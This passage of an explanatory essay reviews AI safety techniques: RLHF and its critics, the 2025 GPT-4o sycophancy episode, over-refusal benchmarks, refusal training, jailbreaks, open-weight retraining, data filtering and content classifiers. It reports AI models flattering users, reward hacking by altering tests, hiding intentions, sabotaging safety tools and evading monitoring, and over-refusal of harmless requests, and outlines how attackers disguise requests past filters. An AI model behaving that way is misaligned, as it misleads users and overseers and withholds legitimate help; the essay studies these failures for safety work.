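Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 project and worked at OpenAI until the start of 2021, defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it to take the actions they rate highly. He always expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it can do something irreversible.

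He wanted to work on the remedies. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge see which is right. Another is to have AI systems help people evaluate work they could not evaluate alone. Both require learning a reward from scarce human judgements, so someone had to make that work first. A working version would also let researchers see which predicted failures actually occur. And researchers would struggle to interest other scientists in a speculative problem with RLHF when nobody had built it and it would fix plenty of ordinary problems in current models.

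Christiano did not think all research on RLHF was worthwhile. He rejected the "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and said each project needed an argument that it addressed an important failure. Making a chatbot more pleasant would not meet that standard. He favoured, for example, work on failures too rare to appear in the training data and on questions whose answers raters cannot easily judge.

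As for the downside, he thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at the time because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it mattered more. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also thought it generally unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public will resent taxes more.

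His critics also worried that RLHF can create a false sense of security by hiding problems without fixing them. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of a system misleading its overseers. He doubted that leaving superficial faults in place would push companies towards deeper solutions, because he thought they would find another superficial fix.

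The sharpest criticism came in the comments under Christiano's post. One critic was baffled that he could call RLHF unimportant to companies just after ChatGPT's success. The critic thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. He also recalled telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, while its defenders said it would not.

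Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but much of the disagreement came from different definitions of AI investment. The critic put the total at $200–500 billion a year, including spending inside companies such as Google. Christiano had assumed a narrower definition, and said he would probably accept an increase of 2–5% on the larger total.

They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up AI development. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had simply not released it, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go disproportionately to companies trying to build very powerful systems and expected Google and Microsoft to race each other. In the invented example from the previous section, each lost month raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points.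 At that rate, the release would have added between 0.07 and 0.28 points by Christiano's estimate, and between about 0.6 and 1.1 by the critic's. Only the critic's figure would outweigh the technique's 0.5-point benefit in that example.

### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Both estimates are about ChatGPT, so we can learn little about RLHF from them unless ChatGPT depended on it. The timing suggests that RLHF alone was not enough to cause the excitement about ChatGPT. OpenAI published the InstructGPT method in March 2022 and sold access to InstructGPT models well before ChatGPT, but those models caused far less excitement. Christiano thought the main differences were that ChatGPT was built for conversation and was easy for anyone to try, at a time when most people had not noticed how good language models had become.

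RLHF might still have been necessary. The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of two OpenAI models. VentureBeat reported that text-davinci-002 had learned from human-written demonstrations and from model answers with high scores, while text-davinci-003, released the same week as ChatGPT, used full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was better by a real but modest amount. A commenter who had tried to hold conversations with the older model found ChatGPT far better. Neither observation is strong evidence of RLHF's effect, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. The older model also learned from human feedback, since people had chosen the answers it was trained to imitate.

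The critic's second piece of evidence was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, using the next best method, and ended up with a product too erratic to sell. This relied on an outsider's guess about the training method. One reply in the comments was that Microsoft had done the job badly, since earlier models trained without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Another was that RLHF makes only a modest difference to a model's good answers and a larger difference to how often it gives bad ones. If so, tests on ordinary questions would understate RLHF's commercial value, because a company's decision to release a chatbot depends heavily on the chatbot's worst answers.

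Later testimony supports Christiano. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, said in a 2024 interview that repeated rounds of supervised tuning could have produced something close to it, according to *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a machine-written summary from TwinMind. Schulman specialises in reinforcement learning and had no obvious reason to play down its importance. Google was also building chatbots at the time, though mainly for entertainment.

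RLHF therefore probably made a chatbot like ChatGPT better and easier to release, and may have brought it forward by some months, but something similar would have appeared without RLHF. So $10 billion is far too high an estimate of what RLHF itself added. A better measure, which Christiano suggested, is how much investment RLHF moved forward and by how long. He expected the public to discover how capable language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, which was less than four months after ChatGPT. But GPT-4 also used RLHF, so this comparison only shows what would have happened without ChatGPT, not without RLHF.

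The critic had a good reply to the claim that others would have done the work, which was that the likely substitutes came from the same community. He pointed out that the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, and that Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully against it.

Christiano's estimate of the benefits has a similar weakness. He argued that RLHF was bound to come eventually, and that doing it early was valuable because it let researchers start sooner on the harder problems. In the comments he conceded that most of this follow-up work had not gone well on models as large as GPT-3. Debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime,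 which he called the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact. The early start did produce people who knew how to train large models on human judgements, though this was a smaller benefit than he had hoped for.

Christiano also thought his critics were wrong to focus on RLHF. In his view, the strongest argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped to train large language models at all, and RLHF was a small part of that work.

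### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

More direct evidence of what happens when a company trains a model on people's approval came in 2025. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days later, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

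OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why a model update increased sycophancy. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

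OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see this was a mistake, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

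This was not a near-catastrophe, and OpenAI noticed the fault within days and reversed it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company afterwards promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. Still, RLHF had failed in the way people had predicted, by increasing approval at the expense of what the approval was meant to measure. Christiano had accepted in the 2023 discussion that models trained this way would probably seek high ratings by bad means as well as good ones.

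The episode also tests the idea that a company's interest in a good product will make the product safe. Commercial pressure helped cause the fault, since the company was trying to please its users, and then helped correct it because millions of people could see it. Users would be just as pleased with a system that concealed a dangerous fault, so nobody would complain.

### Reward hacking that spread

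More worrying evidence came from a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. It examined whether reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the developer intended, changes how a model behaves in other situations. For example, a programming model can alter the automatic tests that check its work instead of fixing the code. Developers had usually treated reward hacking as a nuisance that makes a product less reliable.

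The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks. The tasks came from real training environments that Anthropic had used to develop its Claude models, according to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do.

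Anthropic then tried to repair the model with RLHF. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment* reports that the model behaved better in conversation but stayed misaligned when it wrote code or acted as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself. Someone who tested the repaired model only by talking to it would have concluded that the repair had worked. The remaining misalignment is the study's most important result for catastrophic risk, because a catastrophe caused by an AI system's own actions would almost certainly involve a system acting as an agent, whereas conversation is what most customers see and what human raters can judge most easily.

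Telling the model in its instructions that reward hacking was acceptable was simpler and more effective. It reduced misalignment at the end of training by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. Strict instructions not to cheat made misalignment worse. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to break rules in general, while one that has permission learns only to cheat on tests.

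The study is limited evidence about ordinary products because the researchers had told the model how to cheat and the rewards came from automatic tests of code. It shows that RLHF can fail to remove such behaviour, but not that human feedback causes it.

Later work suggests that this kind of partial repair is common. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) concludes that common remedies can hide the problem, so that a model seems well behaved until something in the context triggers the bad behaviour. Two months earlier, Maxime Riché and a co-author had argued that a related effect confounds the evidence for giving models permission to cheat. Anthropic also trained a much larger model on 80 of its own training environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well in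 tests where nothing was obviously grading it.

The problem also occurs in models that researchers have not deliberately made worse. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading companies' models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as agents. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems that year, the company admitted that its checks before release had not indicated misalignment so severe.

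### Models that can follow rules

The best argument that instruction tuning reduces catastrophic risk is that it made language models steerable enough to be given rules. If a developer had told the original GPT-3 never to help with a nerve agent, the model might have treated the sentence as the opening of an article and continued it. A tuned model can apply a rule to cases that its trainers never covered. For example, more than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet it could sometimes follow instructions in other languages, though it often answered in English.

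OpenAI relied on this ability during the GPT-4o episode. Late that Sunday night, before restoring the old version, it reduced much of the harm by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. Refusal training needs the same ability, and the InstructGPT paper already anticipated using its method to make models refuse some requests.

The argument supports instruction tuning more than RLHF specifically, because supervised tuning also produces models that follow instructions. It also implies that safety researchers deserve little credit for steerability, because companies would have made their models steerable anyway. Hardly anyone would pay for a model that answers a request for a story with more requests for stories. Steerability helps malicious users too, so whether it lowers the risk from misuse depends on whether the model still follows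 the developer's rules when a user tries to get around them.

Reducing the risk from a system's own actions also requires the system to follow rules when breaking them would earn a reward, and so far systems do this unreliably. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about misaligned AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that modern agents often cheat, and sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while mentioning it in their written reasoning. It also cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit justification in that reasoning, so people who read the reasoning can catch many of them for now.

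## Refusal training

A model that can follow rules can also follow a rule not to answer certain requests. Refusal training mainly addresses misuse. It does much less to prevent a system from acting dangerously on its own, because that can happen without anyone making a harmful request.

### How developers train refusals

Developers start with a written policy. OpenAI sorts sensitive requests into categories such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content and privacy, and writes a specification for each that separates acceptable from unacceptable answers. In the simplest form of training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with polite refusals, much as they show it good answers to ordinary requests in supervised tuning. They then use preference data, from human raters or from AI models applying written principles, to train a reward model to score a refusal above a dangerous answer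 and a useful answer above a pointless refusal.

Newer models also reason about the policy. OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment for its reasoning models o1 and o3, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes. The developer adds the policy to a request, tells a reasoning model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, which can also see the policy, removes unsafe answers. The developer then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the request, so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason from it. Finally, the developer refines the model with reinforcement learning.

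Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, give an example of how refusal training can fail. They asked o3 a technical question about remotely igniting a material used in fireworks, and it answered in full. When they asked for the same information more bluntly, it refused. The training had taught o3 to judge what a user seemed to want, and a user with bad intentions can seem harmless.

### Protecting a reputation and preventing mass harm

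Refusing to write a racist insult or a sex scene mainly protects the company selling the model from bad press and lawsuits, while refusing to help someone grow a dangerous virus might prevent a pandemic. Other refusals, such as those about suicide or child abuse, can prevent terrible harm to individuals, which is reason enough to train them, but they don't reduce catastrophic risk.

Developers test these refusals separately and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how often the models avoided breaking policy in difficult conversations drawn from real use. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 98% on hate, 95% on sexual content and 71% on gore. Tests of biological and cyber requests appear much later, under OpenAI's policy for severe risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude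 Mythos 5.1 is divided similarly, and groups ordinary breaches of the usage policy with child safety, mental health and political bias. It covers chemical and biological weapons in a chapter on catastrophic risk, and hacking in a different chapter.

How often a model breaks policy is a sensible measure of the risk to a company's reputation. OpenAI estimated, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies. The same measure is nearly useless for biological weapons, because hardly any users are trying to make one. A refusal reduces catastrophic risk only if it makes a catastrophe harder for a determined and capable person to cause.

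A model can also score worse on ordinary content without making a catastrophe more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on gore than its predecessor, which scored 80%, and OpenAI still released it.

### Over-refusal and the pressure to refuse less

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023), an early test of it, found the problem in several leading models and attributed it to oversensitivity to particular words. A model might refuse to answer a question about how to "blow up" a balloon, for example. *OR-Bench* (2024) automatically generates large numbers of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It counts a refusal as excessive when a safe and plausible answer is possible. Its examples include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

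A program that scores these tests by searching for phrases such as "I can't help" will miss answers that politely avoid the question, and may count a useful answer that opens with an apology as a refusal. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, one of which combined questions from XSTest and OR-Bench. Detecting refusals by keyword instead of using a model as the judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the paper's five exploratory findings.

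Companies have a commercial reason to reduce over-refusal, since a customer whose legitimate question is refused may take it to a competitor. Over-refusal can also hurt a model's public rankings. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when safeguards blocked a prompt that independent evaluators had sent to Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, the evaluators could retry it on an older model or score the task as a failure.

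OpenAI's biology tests show how this pressure can affect refusals that matter for catastrophic risk. The figures below are for the models alone, without the separate classifiers that also check their answers.

| Model | Safe answers to the most dangerous requests | Safe answers to dual-use requests | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
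| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI cut needless refusals from about 30% to about 1%, while unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. Customers would notice only the first change. But the trade-off is not fixed, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released two months after GPT-5.6, did far better on dangerous requests and only slightly worse on harmless ones.

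Outside testers got worse results. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds that the best models refuse over 90%. Astra refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95% of the harmless ones. SecureBio and OpenAI used different prompts and scored answers differently. OpenAI counts a cautious partial answer as safe, while SecureBio counts it as a failure if it answers the question in substance. SecureBio notes that the answers it counts as failures vary in risk.

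Companies can also reduce the commercial cost of refusals by vetting users. By default, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing code to show that a security flaw could be exploited, compared with 92% for vetted defenders in an OpenAI access programme. This lets a company sell a dangerous ability to customers with a legitimate use for it while refusing everyone else, though it depends on good vetting.

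### Safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI presented a new way to train refusals, which Yuan and colleagues call safe completion, and said it was better for both users and safety. The model is trained to give the most helpful answer that the policy allows, rather than to decide whether a request is acceptable. It can answer in full, give only general information, or decline with a reason and suggest alternatives. Under the old policy, OpenAI's models refused anything that looked like a request for advice on wrongdoing, but the new test is whether the answer would make harm materially easier. A model may therefore describe common methods of car theft in broad terms, but it should still refuse a user who announces an intention to hurt someone.

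The reward for an answer during reinforcement learning is

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might have *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 and earn 0.1 (these scores are invented). General advice with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 would earn 0.6. But a complete answer that slightly breaks the policy, with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.7, would earn 0.7. The formula thus lets helpfulness make up for a small violation, and the safety of the trained model depends on how harshly the grader marks borderline answers.

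Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions but differed from o3 in many other ways. Another AI model graded the answers to about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users.

In the controlled experiment, safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. The helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain came from how the scale works. A flat refusal gets the lowest mark, so adding some safety advice raises the score almost automatically. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious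 ones.

The researchers also had people judge answers to 2,000 prompts, without showing them OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Answers judged safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The results most relevant to catastrophic risk come from 620 prompts about biology. In the controlled experiment, safe completion made answers about half a point more helpful. It did not increase the share of safe answers, but the unsafe ones tended to be less harmful. GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3. Of its unsafe answers, 14.7% were rated as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from safe completion.

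The evidence that safe completion improves the product is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents catastrophes. It has a plausible advantage over refusal training, because disguising a request should help less when the model judges its own answer. But the test prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and the researchers graded each answer separately, whereas somebody making a weapon would ask many questions and could combine the answers.

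OpenAI went on to use safe completions in all the GPT-5 models. Other researchers have also moved away from flat refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and offering a constructive alternative.

### What refusals cost an attacker

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many requests without being redesigned for each one, and OpenAI expects some to exist for any model like its own.

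Refusals that sometimes fail can still reduce risk when the developer hosts the model. OpenAI thinks a novice trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so one successful jailbreak would not be enough. It relies on refusals, blocked answers and account bans to create "meaningful friction". Each failed attempt also gives the company a chance to notice the attacker. When the company finds a weakness, it can fix it for all users at once.

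Astra's results suggest how much harder forbidden answers can be to get after training. Without its other safeguards, Astra resisted 98.2% of a fixed set of attacks on the most dangerous biology topics, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3%. The comparison overstates Astra's advantage because OpenAI had used AI models to design the attacks against earlier models. But if these rates held for every attempt, an attacker who needed 30 forbidden answers would have to make about 33 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol and about 1,700 on Astra. It would be hard to make 1,700 attempts without attracting attention.

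A universal jailbreak would undo most of that advantage, since the attacker could find it once and keep using it. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. The testers had information from OpenAI that real attackers lack. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected to find more. Four private companies later tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits.

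### When anyone can retrain the model

Refusals offer far less protection when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model privately, so the developer cannot watch for suspicious requests, ban an account or recall the copies. An attacker can also train the model to stop refusing.

OpenAI measured the effect before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, who could retrain a model but not build one as good from scratch. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and found that it could keep its general abilities. They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible by training one version on biology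 with web browsing and another on 264 hacking challenges.

On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After retraining, it scored above the researchers' 20% estimate of expert performance. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Retraining barely improved its hacking, partly because the released model had never refused the hacking tests.

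Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained model with o3, which OpenAI had judged unable to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It was generally somewhat better at biology than other open-weight models, but the researchers had not retrained those models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained versions stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk.

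The case for releasing gpt-oss thus depended on the limits of the model's abilities, even after hostile retraining, and not on its refusals. That case weakens as open models improve. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

A capable open model also makes refusals by hosted models less useful. If someone can get the same help from an open model whose refusals others have removed, a refusal by ChatGPT does little to stop them. Refusals still matter where the hosted model can give better help, which is also where the danger is greatest.

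### Removing the knowledge before training

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place and teaches the model not to share it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from acquiring that knowledge at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, they flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the data for the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

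The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. Models can guess some multiple-choice answers without knowing any biology, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never saw the choices together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance outside biology did not suffer.

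O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas attackers can usually undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps. This is much closer to the right test of risk reduction than a refusal rate, because it measures how much work an attacker has to do. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, a tiny effort compared with the one Wallace and colleagues imagined, so a well-funded attacker might still succeed.

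Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied the missing information with the question. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, kept filtered models from using the supplied text. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds less danger in this situation, because someone who can find the right text could read it without the model.

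OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only part of a model's biology data may do little. OpenAI cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half. Once its refusals were trained away, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. This result may differ from that of *Deep Ignorance* because half the data was still enough to learn from, or because a more capable model can work out what is missing.

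Most customers would gain nothing from a model with less knowledge of viruses, and some biologists would lose a useful tool, so a company has less commercial reason to filter training data than to improve refusals. As a partial remedy for hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the removed knowledge in a separate database that the model can access only when working for trusted users.

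## Content filters

Content filters are a second defence for cases where refusal training fails. A developer can retrain them without retraining the model. Like refusals, though, filters work reliably only on models that the developer hosts. Anyone who runs a published model on their own computer can leave the filter out.

### How a filter works

Most modern filters are language models, usually small ones, trained to recognise harmful text. An input classifier reads a request before the model answers it. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still writing, so it can stop the answer partway through. Each classifier estimates how likely the text is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold.

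A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a classifier gives a student's question about vaccine production a score of 0.4, and a well-disguised request for help with a weapon a score of 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 lets both through, and one of 0.3 blocks both. No threshold blocks only the dangerous request, so the developer needs a better classifier.

When a filter flags a request, the system can refuse it, send it to a less capable model, or pass it to a slower and more accurate classifier for a second check.

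### Rare harms and innocent users

When a harm is very rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and two filters, each of which catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. One filter targets abusive language, which occurs in one conversation in a hundred. The other targets attempts to make biological weapons, which occur in one in a million.

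| | Abusive language | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations per day | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Harmful conversations blocked | 950,000 | 95 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of blocked conversations that are harmful | 91% | 0.09% |

In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly blocks, then the harmful share of everything blocked is

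*cp* / ( *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*) )

When *p* is tiny, this share depends mostly on how *p* compares with *f*. Even if the weapons filter's error rate were ten times lower, at 0.01%, it would still block about 105 innocent people for every attacker. The filter may be worth running anyway, because a blocked user loses one answer and a pandemic can kill millions. But the company can't ban everyone the filter catches, and its staff can't read 100,000 conversations a day to find the 95 from attackers.

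### Filters that customers want

Businesses want general moderation filters for their own products. A bank, for example, will pay for a filter that stops its chatbot from swearing at account holders, even if the filter is right only nine times out of ten. MediaPost reported that hackers quickly found ways past filters that Microsoft and Meta introduced in 2024, and that the companies later fixed the filters. Fixing a filter after hackers get past it is normal for a commercial product, but it would be a poor way to prevent a pandemic.

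A filter that blocks help with chemical and biological weapons has almost no value to the customers it applies to. They pay for the computing power it uses and notice it only when it blocks something harmless. Such a filter is therefore better evidence than a moderation filter that a developer is trying to reduce catastrophic risk, although it also protects the developer from the scandal of having helped a terrorist.

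### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic developed its best-known filters of this narrow kind to meet commitments in its safety policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company trained them. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals. The researchers then used a language model without refusal training to write requests and answers of every kind on the list. They translated and paraphrased these examples, disguised some with known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added a large amount of harmless text so that the classifiers would learn what ordinary requests look like. To cover a new danger, the developer can edit the list and generate new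 examples.

After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the answer stops there.

Anthropic tested an early version by red-teaming, which means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some extracted harmful information.

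This early version also refused many more harmless requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it on automatically generated attacks it had not seen in training. The system refused more than 95% of these attacks with the filter and 14% without it. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. For the illustrative chatbot above, that rise would mean 380,000 more refused conversations a day.

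The headline results come from two different filters. People spent thousands of hours attacking the first, which was too strict for a commercial product. The second was practical to deploy but faced only automated attacks. Combining the two sets of figures makes the system look better than the evidence supports.

### Cheaper filters

Further testing found that attackers could disguise requests and answers so that neither looked harmful when a classifier checked it alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that such disguises also lowered the model's accuracy on a difficult science test, from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another. An attacker who gets past a filter this way may therefore get inaccurate answers, but the gap between the two disguises suggests that someone could find one that lowers accuracy less.

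Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic made three changes. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, so that the exchange classifier had to check only suspicious conversations. Finally, they replaced the front classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as it writes. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. The probe also makes different mistakes from a classifier outside the model, so the two are more accurate together. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the outside classifier, and the score for those conversations is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

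In each round of red-teaming, an attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older filters | Serious weaknesses found | Red-teaming queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
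| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the best supported of these results. If the older filters added about the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table, because the testers found so few weaknesses. They found one in 198,000 queries, when they would have found about 1.7 at the two-classifier system's rate and only 3.7 even at the older filters' rate.

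Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They had not found one for the two-classifier system either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The value of red-teaming hours as evidence therefore depends a great deal on who does the testing.

A narrow filter has become much cheaper to run and now blocks about one real request in 2,000. That weakens the commercial case against having one. Running one is also a smaller sacrifice than it was in 2025, so it is weaker evidence of how much a company is willing to give up for safety.

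### Automated attackers

Anthropic ran further bug bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September 2026. It then built an automated red-teaming system and tested it with the same eight questions against three generations of the classifiers used in its products. Anthropic announced in October that the system had beaten the best human attack in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier generation, and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

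This helps a company repair its own filters, since it can look for weaknesses before each release instead of waiting months for outsiders to report them. But it also suggests that a capable attacker with a similar system could do in two days what took the best bounty hunters months. Because the result only compares the system with the bounty hunters, it doesn't show how much dangerous detail either extracted. Anthropic has promised a fuller account.

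The filters have also become harder to judge from the 2025 and early 2026 tests. Withstanding thousands of hours of human attacks was reassuring when people were the strongest attackers available. If software is now better at attacking, a filter that passed those tests may still fail against it.

### Going around the filter

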